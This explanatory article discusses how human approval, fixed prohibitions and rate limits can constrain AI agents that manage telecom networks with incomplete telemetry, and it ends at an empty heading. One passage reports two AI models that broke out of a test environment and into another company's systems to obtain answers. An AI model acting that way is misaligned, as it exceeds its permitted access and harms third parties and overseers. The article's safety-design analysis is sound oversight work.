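# Human authorisation and no-go zones for AI control of networks that can be only partly observed

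## How AI controls a network, and what it cannot see

In network operations, human authorisation means that a named person approves a specific action before a machine carries it out. A no-go zone is a set of actions that an AI system may not take on its own, or equipment that it may not change on its own, however confident it is. Engineers have proposed both as limits on AI systems that change settings in telephone, data and power networks. These systems rely on telemetry, the measurements and status reports that equipment sends to whoever manages it. Telemetry is often late, partial or missing. Engineers use the term incomplete observability when the available telemetry is not enough to determine the network's state.

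### The parts of a network

A phone connects by radio to the nearest mast. The masts and their radio equipment make up the radio access network, or RAN. The transport network, mostly routers and optical fibre, carries data from the RAN to the core, where software checks who the subscriber is, sets up the connection and passes the data to the internet or another operator. Services such as voice, broadband and emergency calls run on top of these networks. Much of the software now runs in data centres. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts data centres as a separate domain alongside the RAN, transport and core. It describes each domain as giving a controller telemetry to read (counters, alarms, logs and maps of what connects to what) and settings to change.

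Engineers also divide a network by function, into planes. The user plane carries traffic, such as a video on its way to a phone. The control plane decides where traffic goes, for example when a router announces to its neighbours that it can reach a certain range of addresses. The management plane consists of the connections and accounts through which operators reach and configure equipment, such as an engineer's login to a router. A bad setting on one mast affects the phones near it, but a bad routing announcement can divert traffic across a whole country, and a mistake in the management plane can lock out the engineers who would have to repair it.

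### One closed control loop

In a closed control loop, software measures the network, decides, acts and measures again. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, trace the usual template to research on self-managing computers, which split the work into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution around a shared store of knowledge. Energy saving makes a convenient example. Operators build mobile networks for the busiest hour, so at night many cells (the areas that single radio transmitters serve) burn power for almost nobody. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) gives the rules for a controller that puts such cells to sleep. One round goes like this:

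1. Base stations report how many phones each cell serves and what share of its radio capacity they use. The controller also receives the strength at which each phone picks up neighbouring cells.
2. The controller looks for cells with no phones at all, and for small cells that use less than 50% of their capacity.
3. An empty cell can go to sleep at once, unless it woke so recently that a protection timer is still running. For a cell with phones, the controller checks that every phone has somewhere to go: a neighbour that is itself under 50% load and that the phone receives at better than −110 dBm, a weak but usable signal.
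4. If every phone passes, the phones move to the neighbours and the cell goes to sleep.
5. The next round of reports arrives, and the controller starts again.

The last step is necessary even when every check has passed. For example, if a cell at 45% load hands all its users to a single neighbour of similar size, also at 45%, the neighbour ends up near 90%, which only a fresh measurement reveals. The base station's reply is not enough either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision software in network control loops, separates the acknowledgement of a command from the later change in the measurements, and requires a further check of the outcome before anyone can call the service sound.

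These rules are simple enough for a person to write down. An AI system takes over steps 2 and 3. It uses either a trained model in place of the fixed thresholds or a language model that reads logs and drafts a change. In both cases it depends on the same reports and changes the same settings.

### Fast and slow controllers

Control loops run at very different speeds. The clearest scheme comes from O-RAN, a set of specifications that lets radio equipment from different makers work together and lets outside software steer it through two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). According to the specification published by the European standards body ETSI (2026), loops through the slower, non-real-time RIC typically take one second or more, while loops through the faster, near-real-time RIC take on the order of ten milliseconds or more. The base station runs its own loops below ten milliseconds, for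 instance to decide which phone transmits next.

| Where the loop runs | Typical loop time | Applications | What they work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC | 1 second or more | rApps | Network-wide data, history, management records |
| Near-real-time RIC | About 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | Recent measurements from cells and phones, policies from rApps |
| Base station | Under 10 milliseconds | Built-in software; researchers have proposed dApps | Local radio data |

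The slow controller often sets the rules that a faster loop follows. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) describes a cell-sleep scheme in which the base station puts cells to sleep and wakes them within seconds or less, while an rApp may reset the thresholds only every 15 minutes or less often. According to ETSI, stability requires the slow loop to take significantly longer than the fast one for any given use case. Otherwise, each loop would react to changes the other had not finished making.

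The speed of each control loop also limits which decisions a person can approve. Collecting data, sending it, choosing an action and carrying it out all have to fit within the loop time. Nobody can read and approve a proposal in ten milliseconds, or even in one second. A person could review the new thresholds every quarter of an hour, but not each sleep decision that follows from them.

### How autonomous networks are now

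The TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, grades networks on a scale from 0 to 5. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, set out the levels, here in shortened form:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every changing task |
| 1 | Assisted | Runs specific repetitive subtasks that people have configured in advance |
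| 2 | Partial | Closes the loop for certain units, under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes as they happen and adjusts itself in certain domains, under policies that people can reprogram |
| 4 | High | Makes decisions across domains, from predictions and continuous learning |
| 5 | Full | Closes the loop across services, domains (partners' included) and the whole life of a service |

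The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the contested one. At Level 3, Webb and Bushaus write, machines help people make decisions and still rely on human oversight. At Level 4, the system makes the decisions.

Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, according to the TM Forum's March 2026 report, whose figures appear in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Of 125 people surveyed at 80 companies, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Webb and Bushaus also put most operators between Levels 2 and 3 in December 2024, so the typical operator has not moved far, although several now have Level 4 certificates for particular domains.

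All these numbers are uncertain. The TM Forum found its own rating tool too subjective and too high-level, and an Accenture study that Fierce Network also cites put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Part of the gap probably comes from whether one rates a single well-automated task or the whole company. *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*, the consultancy Bain's analysis of 45 operators' self-assessments, shows how much ratings can vary between tasks. Energy saving averaged 3.9, while network change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration from new services to upgrades, averaged 1.9. Operators have therefore automated least in change management, where a dispute about authority matters most. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes a similar stage for the newer AI agents, which take several steps towards a goal by themselves.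 It reports that operators use these agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and treat action without people as a longer-term ambition.

### What observability means

Observability is a concept from control theory that goes back to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018) describes it as the ability to reconstruct a system's state in finite time from a limited set of measured variables. A system is not observable if its outputs do not determine its state. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that feedback control may then fail, because it needs reliable real-time estimates of the state.

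In the sleeping-cell example, let *d* be the number of phones trying to use a cell, and let *h* be 1 if its radio works and 0 if it has failed. The controller receives only the number of connected phones, *y* = *h* × *d*. This number is 0 both for a working cell in an empty business district (*h* = 1, *d* = 0) and for a broken cell with forty phones trying to use it (*h* = 0, *d* = 40). The energy-saving rule puts both cells to sleep, and the operator's screen then shows the broken cell as sleeping.

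One reading cannot distinguish the two states, but a series of readings might. If the morning crowd arrives and the count stays at zero, the innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. This works only while the cell is awake. A sleeping cell also reports zero, so a controller that puts the cell to sleep removes the evidence that would have corrected it.

*Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) simulated outages in records from four real networks by dividing a cell's traffic and active users by three. In one network, a test for unusual cells was nearly useless, flagging 24% of the affected cells and 19% of the healthy ones. This was partly because a cell that has lost traffic resembles the same cell in a quiet hour, and partly because the test looked for deviation in either direction when only a fall mattered. More data can also help. *Uncovering Issues in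 the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) compares a cell with others that cover the same area, to check whether users who left it connected to those cells instead.

In other cases, more readings from the same instruments would not help. Let the vector *x* be the state of every node in a network, and let the matrix *A* describe how the nodes influence one another. The measurements are *y* = *Cx*, where *C* records which quantities are measured. If some of the links change, *A* becomes *A* + Δ. *Identifying Network Structure of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that the two networks give identical measurements from every starting state, for all time, exactly when *CA*<sup>*k*</sup> = *C*(*A* + Δ)<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* = 0, 1, …, *n*, where *n* is the number of nodes. This means the effects of the changed links never reach a monitored point. A better model cannot recover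 the difference from those measurements, so somebody has to add a sensor or bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

### Why telemetry falls short

Real networks seldom meet that strict condition. Their telemetry falls short for more ordinary reasons, most commonly the sampling interval. *Kairos* (2025), a study of energy saving in radio units, classified each millisecond of a cell's activity as active or idle. Half of the idle periods lasted no more than two milliseconds, and 99% no more than eight. A counter that averages over one second reduces this activity to a single load figure, which can be the same for a steady trickle of data as for a series of bursts.

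A central controller also works from data that is already out of date. It learns the state of a router only after a message has crossed the network, so its data on distant routers is older than its data on nearby ones. *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms* (2026) includes this delay in its simulations, while many idealised models leave it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training controllers by trial and error, recommends tracking the age of the latest telemetry so that the controller does not treat an old reading as a new one. According to the guide, stale telemetry in O-RAN systems is often a larger source of failure than the neural network's own errors.

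Some equipment never reports the data a controller would need. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) states that the standard link between the base station and the fast RIC does not carry the raw radio signal. An xApp may therefore detect that a cell's performance has dropped but lack the signal that would identify interference as the cause.

Boundaries between vendors, owners and departments also limit what a controller can see. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, found that different vendors expose similar measurements under different names and definitions, and over different reporting periods. If one vendor's "load" is an average over one minute and another's is an average over fifteen, a controller that compares them may move users towards the busier cell. Information is also divided between a phone application and the network operator. The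 application has information about its own needs, such as a low battery, but none about the network, while the operator can measure the signal but not why the application needs it. In the survey behind TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 61% of respondents rated data quality as very challenging for autonomous networks, and 45% said the same of data silos.

The most awkward gaps come from faults that cut off telemetry along with the service. A broken fibre may carry both a mast's traffic and its status reports. ETSI's specification allows an arrangement in which the radio unit on the mast connects for management only to the distributed unit, the part of the base station that handles scheduling. If the distributed unit fails, the management system can no longer monitor the radio unit, even if the radio unit is working perfectly. Telemetry is thus most likely to disappear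 when an operator most wants it, and the main dispute in the sections ahead is whether a controller should still act without it. An attacker can also make reports arrive complete and on time but wrong. Mayhoub and colleagues list false measurements, injected through a compromised base station, among the threats to O-RAN.

### Authorisation, oversight and no-go zones

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit on an AI system that people often confuse. The system's output may be only advice, it may need a person's approval, or the system may execute it by itself within a set scope. Human authorisation is the approval in the second case, and each approval covers one action.

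Human oversight is wider than authorisation. It covers people's ability to monitor, override or stop a system, whether or not they approve each action. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), a draft circulated among internet engineers, describes this sort of power as the capability to observe, constrain, correct and terminate agents at any point. In the companion draft by Ma (2026), however, the "supervisor" can be an automated system with high privileges.

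A winter storm in January 2026 illustrates the difference between sign-off and oversight. T-Mobile's chief technology officer told an industry conference that the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected (Fierce Network). At one minute each, approving them all would have taken 500 hours. Oversight would have required only that someone watch the results and be able to halt the process. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks* (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight as essential for strategic decisions and exceptions, even at Level 4.

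A no-go zone makes an action unavailable to the AI system, so it involves no case-by-case approval or monitoring. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation that makes the distinction precise. It describes each level of authority *k* by three sets: the tools the AI system may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates, which are checks outside the AI system that a proposed action must pass before it reaches the network. Human authorisation adds a person's approval to the gates. A no-go zone removes a tool from the second set at every level, so no gate can let the action through. Oversight does not appear in the three sets because it is a power over the whole system.

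There are four competing views on how to use these limits. Supporters of fixed prohibitions want to bar AI systems from certain actions and equipment, however good the evidence in a particular case. Supporters of human approval would let an AI system propose almost any action, provided that a person approves each high-risk one before it happens. Supporters of risk scoring would replace the fixed list by rating each action as it comes up, and use the rating to decide whether the action goes ahead, undergoes more checks or waits for a person. Others want people to control only policy, setting the goals and boundaries within which machines take every individual action.

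## The case for fixed prohibitions

Under a fixed prohibition on routing changes, an agent that traced a fault to a bad routing rule would have to leave the repair to an engineer, even if its diagnosis were correct. Supporters accept the resulting delay because a prohibition needs very little information to work.

### Why a list works without good telemetry

Suppose an AI system proposes to shut down a router's port "mgmt0", through which engineers log in. A gate with a fixed list checks the action and port against entries that people wrote beforehand, and rejects the proposal because "mgmt" is a protected name. A gate that judged each case on its merits would also need an estimate of the network's state, which late or missing telemetry makes less accurate. The gate with the fixed list needs only the proposed action, so gaps and delays in telemetry don't affect its decision.

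A check against a fixed list of prohibitions takes little code, and engineers can test it against every entry on the list, but they cannot test a language model against every log file it might read. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*, a report from an alliance of mobile operators, calls for a final check on an agent's output before it reaches live equipment. The report's reason is that an agent can hallucinate a command even after the policy software has made a logical decision.

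A list of prohibited actions also protects the network when the AI system is confidently wrong. Suppose a right change gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9. Acting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. A model that reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time will act, and lose an average of 1 unit per action (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9). A prohibition applies however confident the model is, so overconfidence does no damage where an action is prohibited.

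For rare disasters, nobody may have a usable estimate of the risk. If an action has gone well *n* times in a row, and the trials were independent, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a change to routing policy has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a national outage, an operator would need about 300,000 such changes in a row without one, and few operators make that many. People who write a list of prohibited actions still have to judge the risk, but they do so once and have time to argue about it.

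The strictest version of this position bars the AI system from making any change. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes a language model that interprets data from the radio network and can request logs or configuration records. The model proposes changes to an operator but may not modify any setting itself. Once the operator approves a proposal, separate orchestration software makes the change. In the notation of Bilal and colleagues, the set of tools for making changes is empty. This is safe, but it gives up the speed that operators wanted from autonomy. It is harder to write a list of prohibitions that still leaves the agent something useful to do.

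### The Smith and Pai draft

Smith and Pai (2026), who work for the networking company Arrcus, attempt such a list in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. As an individual submission, it has no standing as an IETF standard, and it seeks only "informational" status. Internet-Drafts are valid for six months at most, and this one, from March 2026, gives two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026. Smith and Pai write that they drew on experience with AI-mediated device management in production networks, but they report no results from it, so the draft is best read as a careful proposal by two practitioners.

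The proposed agent runs on a router or switch, or has direct access to one. It collects telemetry, and when it detects an anomaly, it sends a structured description to an external language model, which suggests a repair. The model has no access to the device. If the suggestion passes a layer of guardrails, the agent carries it out without human approval. An operator has to turn this on deliberately, because repairs are disabled by default and a separate setting starts the agent in dry-run mode.

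Three lists determine which actions are available to the agent. The developer writes an action registry (*R*), which lists everything the agent can technically do. The operator writes an allow list (*A*) of the actions it approves for its network, and may add a block list (*B*). The agent may use only the actions in (*R* ∩ *A*) \ *B*, meaning those in both the registry and the allow list but not on the block list. If the language model outputs an action outside the registry, the agent discards it.

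The closed registry matters more than the block list, because a block list permits any action that nobody thought to forbid. TM Forum's *The AI did not "go rogue"* recounts how two OpenAI models, during a security test, found an unknown flaw in their test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems to get the answers. Critics of static rules have agents like these in mind. A registry of a dozen named repairs gives such an agent far fewer possible actions than a general command line with some commands removed.

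Smith and Pai also bar the agent from taking any action on certain equipment. It may not touch management interfaces, which it recognises by names containing "mgmt" or "management". It also may not touch loopback interfaces, the virtual ports that often provide a router's fixed address, if their names contain "loopback" or begin with "lo". Operators can add anything else to the protected list. A single match blocks the action, whatever the model recommends and however serious the fault.

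Matching by name is easy to check but crude. An interface named "london-2" would count as a loopback. More seriously, some operators send management traffic through an ordinary port with an ordinary name, which no pattern would catch. Smith and Pai anticipate this and require agents to accept exact names from the operator as well, but the protection then depends on how complete and accurate the operator's inventory is.

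### Ten absolute prohibitions and the reasons for them

On top of these lists, Smith and Pai set ten prohibitions that no configuration can remove. They give them as a plain list. Sorted by the harm that each one prevents, they look like this:

| Reason | What the agent may never do |
|---|---|
| Loss of the operator's own access | Modify access to the management plane; disable or modify authentication or authorisation; shut down all interfaces at once |
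| Network-wide reach | Modify routing policy, route maps or route filters; change BGP autonomous system numbers |
| Irreversibility | Delete any section of the configuration; send configuration, credentials or network maps to outside services that the operator has not set up |
| Removal of the safeguards | Modify its own rules or guardrails; run arbitrary commands; operate without a working audit trail |
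| Danger to life | (No entry) |

Loss of access is a special kind of harm because engineers need access to repair every other kind. An engineer can log in and restore a customer's connection after an agent breaks it, but if the agent breaks the login, somebody may have to drive to the site. Several large outages lasted longer because engineers could not reach their own equipment.

The two routing entries are included because routing changes can affect the whole network. Networks use BGP to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and an autonomous system number identifies each network in those exchanges. A faulty filter on one router can release announcements that other companies' routers act on within minutes. TM Forum likewise distinguishes restarting a non-critical application from altering routing across a national network.

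Irreversibility explains the ban on sending out credentials better than it explains the ban on deletions. Nobody can recall a password once it has left, but an engineer could usually restore a deleted section, because Smith and Pai already require the agent to save a copy of whatever it is about to change and to abandon the repair if the copy fails. Nor do they ban every irreversible action. The agent may take one if the fault is critical, by default once a day for each target.

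The other prohibitions depend on the bans on removing safeguards. If an agent can edit its own list of prohibitions, the list binds it only until the agent changes it. An agent with a general command line could also change a forbidden setting without calling a forbidden action by name.

### Emergency calls and lawful interception

Smith and Pai's draft mentions neither emergency calls nor lawful interception, probably in part because it is about routers and switches, which forward emergency calls like any other packets. NGMN says that "red lines" such as breached performance thresholds, runaway behaviour or a security breach should trigger a kill switch, but its chapter on security and trust does not put any particular equipment off limits.

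Practitioners who run voice networks come closer to making a case for fixed prohibitions. Rakuten Symphony's *AI Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a panel discussion with Sruthi Nair, who directs voice core engineering at the US operator Boost Mobile. In the panel's example, one agent cuts computing resources at a quiet hour to save money while another responds to a risk of dropped calls. The panel considered such conflicts unacceptable on a network that carries calls to 911, the US emergency number. It proposed ranking agents so that no two have equal priority. TM Forum raises a related worry that an agent told to reduce congestion might use up capacity that an emergency service needs. Neither source proposes barring AI systems from the equipment involved.

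A prohibition of that kind would be hard to write. Emergency calls use the same masts, fibre and routers as all other calls, so a list of everything they touch would cover most of the network. An operator could protect the parts used only for emergencies, such as a reserved network slice or the software that directs each call to the right call centre. Elsewhere, the danger depends on how much capacity an action removes and when, which can't be captured in a list of network components.

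A published rule does cover lawful interception, the monitoring of a person's communications under a warrant, but it limits what an AI system may see. In its requirements for mobile networks, ETSI (2026) obliges operators to ensure that unauthorised staff and processes, including AI-based systems, cannot detect an interception. It also bars unauthorised parties from altering or degrading one. The provisions on AI date from June 2019, well before language models entered network operations. A further requirement obliges designers of interception systems to make them compatible with automated network management.

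This leaves a deliberate gap in the AI system's telemetry, which conflicts with Smith and Pai's usual method of protection. They recommend naming the protected resources in every prompt to the language model, so that it does not waste time on proposals that will fail. Naming interception equipment there would disclose it, and ETSI restricts knowledge of such equipment to authorised parties. Even an unexplained refusal could reveal the equipment, for example if 47 ports on a switch accept a change and the 48th does not. The interception system must therefore be designed to keep working while an agent that cannot detect it rearranges the network.

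### Limits on the permitted actions

The agent is left with a short range of repairs, which Smith and Pai rank from least to most disruptive: raising an alert, clearing a counter, asking a neighbouring router to resend its routes, resetting the session with that neighbour, switching an interface on or off, and changing the cost that the routing protocol assigns to a link. The agent should consider the less disruptive repairs first.

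Each action must have exactly one target, such as one interface or one neighbouring router, so a command to reset "all peers" fails automatically. This limits the damage, simplifies rollback, and lets the agent tell which change had which effect. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, a Samsung engineer similarly suggests confining an agent to one network slice, or to restarting one piece of network software, so that a bad repair does not spread.

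Smith and Pai also forbid repairs in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, such as draining traffic from an interface, modifying the interface and then restoring the traffic. If the second step fails halfway, the agent has to improvise in a state that nobody planned for, and Smith and Pai do not trust it to do so.

Rate limits catch whatever the other rules miss:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
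|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour, all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs per target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible repairs per target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Queries to the language model per hour | 20 | 60 |
| Retries for one anomaly before a person takes over | 3 | 5 |

The agent counts its actions from the stored audit trail, so a restart does not reset the totals. If it cannot read the trail, it must assume it has reached the limit, which is one of several places where the design fails closed.

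These limits restrain one faulty agent but do much less about a fault that many agents share. The draft sets no limit for the network as a whole, so an operator with 1,000 routers and an agent on each could see 5,000 repairs in an hour at the default settings, all based on advice from the same language model.

The draft also departs from pure prohibition at one point, which suggests that its authors did not think a list of bans was enough. Developers label every action in the registry as low, medium or high risk, and the operator sets a ceiling, which is medium by default. Any action above the ceiling needs a person's approval. The labels depend on the type of action and do not change with the circumstances, so the approval rule still needs no estimate of the network's state.

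### When the agent must do nothing

If the agent is uncertain whether an action will help or harm, it must leave the network alone and alert a person. Smith and Pai justify this bias by arguing that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. They offer no figures, and the claim is doubtful for faults that get worse if left alone.

The agent must also stop when part of its own machinery fails. Smith and Pai recommend five levels of degradation:

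| Level | Condition | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every component healthy | Everything within its limits, repairs included |
| 1 | Language model unavailable | Monitor, detect and alert |
| 2 | No way to notify people | Monitor, detect and log |
| 3 | Audit trail cannot be written | Keep local logs only |
| 4 | Telemetry collection failed | Shut down safely |

The agent can make repairs only at Level 0, because without the model it cannot analyse the fault, without notifications it would act without the operator's knowledge, and without a log it would leave no record to investigate. The drawback is that a fault which cuts the router off from the outside world also disables the agent, because it can no longer reach its language model.

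A separate rule covers reconvergence. When a link fails, routers inform one another and recalculate their paths, and for a short time they may hold conflicting information about the network. A repair during that time could interfere with a recovery already under way. The agent therefore halts when two or more critical anomalies of certain kinds, such as a lost session with a neighbour and a burst of path calculations, appear in the same round of measurements. Operators can adjust the threshold and the set of measurements. With the default threshold of two, however, a repair may still go ahead at a router on the edge of the disturbance that detects only one lost session.

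None of these rules directly covers incomplete observability. Level 4 applies when the agent cannot collect telemetry from its device, but not when collection works perfectly and the data fits two explanations. In the sleeping-cell example, a broken cell still sends correctly formatted reports on time, and they show zero phones. A comparable agent there would be at Level 0, and it might not invoke the uncertainty rule, because the ordinary explanation at night is that the cell is empty.

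The uncertainty rule is also weaker than the prohibitions because part of it depends on the model's judgement of its own ignorance. Smith and Pai give no measure of uncertainty, but they want every prompt to instruct the model to recommend human intervention when it is unsure. A model that is confidently wrong will not do so, which leaves only the lists, the rate limits and the checks after the repair as safeguards.

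### Separate shutdown systems in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long kept fixed safety limits separate from the control systems they constrain. An ordinary control system might hold the pressure in a vessel near its target. If that system cannot reduce the hazard enough by itself, engineers add a safety function that brings the process to a safe state when the pressure passes a set limit, as Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* explains. IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems, addresses how separate the two must be.

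The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies that buy these systems, lists the parts that engineers have to consider separating: the sensors, the computers that apply the safety logic, the valves or other devices that act, and the wiring. It gives five reasons for separation, all taken from the standard. The first is the risk of common failures, which affect both systems at once. If the ordinary controller's pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, a safety system with its own sensor can still detect a rise in pressure. Separation also leaves engineers free to change the ordinary controls, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it from intruders, and reduces the analysis needed to show that it works.

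The last of these is also an argument for a short list. According to the 61508 Association, ordinary controls change far more often than safety systems, and separating the two avoids having to reassess safety after each change. Language models also change often. If the gate is separate, an operator can replace the model without proving again that it will stay away from the management plane.

Plants differ in how far they separate the safety system from the control system. In an air-gapped design, the safety system has its own network, computers and engineering workstation. Other designs connect the two systems by a simple data link or a shared network, and a few run both on the same computer. The 61508 Association calls the air gap a legacy concept and says shared networks are increasingly common, but it warns that security risks rise with integration. It also says independence is harder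 to demonstrate when both functions share a computer.

By this standard, the guardrails in Smith and Pai's draft are not very separate. Their diagram places the telemetry collectors, the guardrails and the software that executes repairs together on the network device. They want several independent mechanisms to enforce the absolute prohibitions, but both of their examples are software checks on the agent's proposed changes. Giving the agent a login without permission to change routing policy would be closer to plant practice. The router itself would then reject any attempt to do so, even if every guardrail had failed.

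The comparison fails because a telephone network has no safe state to fall back on. Most industrial processes have a state in which nothing more can go wrong, usually with the valves shut and the heat off, but a network that is off cannot carry emergency calls. Smith and Pai instead propose leaving everything as it is, which is safe only if the present condition is tolerable.

### What an agent on one device cannot see

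Smith and Pai confine each agent to its own device. The agent may not change other routers or the controllers above them. This limits what a bad agent can reach directly, but the effects of a permitted action may still spread beyond the device.

Suppose a link from router A carries 6 gigabits per second and begins to show errors. The agent on A switches the interface off, which is one action on one target, without any reading from router B. The traffic moves to a path through B, where the next link can carry 10 gigabits per second and already carries 7. That link is now sent 13, so B discards 3 gigabits per second, possibly including voice calls.

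The check after the repair may not reveal the damage either. Smith and Pai require the agent to collect fresh telemetry from the affected resource and to restore the old setting if any problem at warning level or above appears. Here that resource is the interface on A, whose errors have stopped because it no longer carries any traffic, so the agent could record a success. Meanwhile, the agent on B detects a congested link and may propose its own repair.

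An experienced engineer would first raise the cost of the link on A to move traffic away gradually, then watch the other links before switching the interface off. The ban on multi-step repairs prevents the agent from doing this. The risk labels add to the problem, because Smith and Pai give a change of link cost as an example of high risk and switching an interface as an example of medium risk. At the default ceiling, the agent therefore needs approval for the gentler step of raising the link cost but not for switching the interface off.

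An operator could fix this flaw by moving interface switching to the block list, but the underlying problem would remain because whether an action is harmless often depends on the rest of the network. Fixed prohibitions work best for actions that are dangerous in almost any network state, such as rewriting login rules. Other actions may be harmless one night and damaging the next, and a fixed list can only always forbid them or always allow them.

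### Whether the prohibitions bind the operator

Smith and Pai's first principle is that human authority over the device is supreme. An operator can stop the agent at any moment, and the agent may not delay or demand confirmation. Yet the ten prohibitions apply "regardless of configuration, AI recommendation, anomaly severity, or operator override". Under a literal reading, even an operator cannot authorise a change to a route filter.

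The two are compatible if the prohibitions bind only the agent, and most of the text supports that reading. The draft defines a protected target as something the agent may not modify. Two of the ten bans concern the agent's own rules and its audit trail, and would make no sense as restrictions on an engineer. Smith and Pai also let only people amend the framework. On this reading, an engineer can still log in and rewrite the routing policy by hand, but cannot order the agent to do it.

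Operators cannot lift a fixed prohibition because an instruction to do so may come from a stolen account, or from a tired engineer who wants an alarm to stop. If a valid login were enough, an attacker who obtained one could turn every agent in the network against the network itself.

Banning the agent from modifying management access protects the operator's access, but it can also prolong a lockout. If an engineer mistypes an access rule and locks everyone out of a remote router, the agent on that router may be the only software still able to undo the mistake, and the ban forbids it from doing so. A narrow exception that let the agent restore the last access rules a person had approved would cover this case, but it would also give an attacker a way to bring back an old and weaker rule.

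The operators' panel reported by Rakuten Symphony was less strict. It would let an agent act alone where a proven playbook exists, for instance to remove a faulty node from the network. For router settings, routing logic and subscriber databases, the agent would recommend a change and a person would authorise it. Smith and Pai would not let the agent make a routing-policy change even with a person's authorisation. An engineer would have to enter any change the network needs. This keeps the AI system's errors out of the routing policy but does not prevent the engineer's own errors.

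## The case for human approval of high-risk actions

Supporters of human approval would let an agent draft even the routing-policy changes that Smith and Pai reserve for engineers, and make each change once a named engineer had approved it. They would require a person to approve any action that could do serious harm, and let the agent take harmless actions without approval.

Requiring human approval for high-risk actions lets an operator keep more of the AI system's usefulness, but it gives up the main strength of a fixed list, which works whether or not anybody is paying attention. The approver becomes the safeguard, so the case for approval depends on how much that person improves the decision.

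### Somebody has to answer for it

When an outage cuts off emergency calls, the regulator will ask who decided on the change that caused it, and why. An engineer who approved the change can explain the decision and lose their job over it. Software can't be held to account in that way. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) expresses the same idea: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The US cyber-security agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner bodies issued the guidance jointly.

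Accountability alone is a weaker argument for human approval than its supporters want, because whoever switched a system on and set its limits also answers for what it does without approval. Signing off on each action adds something only if the signer had a real chance to refuse. An engineer with forty seconds and a summary written by the AI system has little chance to do so, and the company mostly gains someone to blame. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that language models and deep-learning systems are often opaque, and they leave open whether the tools that explain a model's reasoning are adequate for industrial plants.

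They recommend that operators log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. This would help in any case, because when an agent works through an engineer's login, the log attributes the agent's changes to the engineer.

### Knowledge that no sensor carries

Suppose the cell again reports zero phones, this time at eight in the evening. Assume that 2% of cells are broken at any moment, that a broken cell always reports zero, and that a working cell in this district is empty half the time at that hour. The chance that this cell is broken is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or about 4%, and a controller would reasonably put it to sleep. An engineer who knows there is a football match next door would put the chance of a working cell being empty at perhaps 1 in 1,000. With the same telemetry, the chance that the cell is broken is then about 95%.

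People in industrial plants have more of this kind of knowledge because they work beside the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC want plants to train their teams to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also note that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in a data set, so developers need operators' expertise to build the model.

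The argument is weaker for a mobile network. The person who approves a change may sit 300 kilometres from the mast and look at the same dashboard that feeds the controller, so their second opinion adds no new evidence. An operator could also give the controller some local knowledge, such as a calendar of football matches. The approver may still know things that nobody recorded, for example that a crew is replacing an antenna this afternoon and forgot to log the work. This happens often enough in practice to matter, but approval helps only if the approver is someone who would have heard about it.

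### Time for other evidence to arrive

Approval also takes time, during which new evidence may arrive, such as late reports, customer complaints or a neighbouring cell filling up. Suppose, as before, that a right change gains 1 unit, a wrong one loses 9, and the model is right 80% of the time. Acting at once loses 1 unit on average. Now suppose that waiting loses *c* units and has a probability *q* of revealing whether the change is right. An approver who goes ahead only on confirmation gains 0.8*q* − *c* on average. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, that is a gain of 0.3. With the same *q*, waiting is better than acting at once until *c* reaches 1.4, though the loss from waiting might well exceed that if a fault is spreading by the minute.

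While a high-risk action awaits approval, a person can look for evidence by ringing the site, asking the customer-service desk, or finding out whether the transport team is in the middle of a repair. A timer would provide the same pause for less money, but it couldn't make these enquiries. The value of the pause therefore depends on whether approvers have the time and contacts to make them. Human approval is also possible only in control loops slow enough for a person to take part.

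### A Dutch study from 2020

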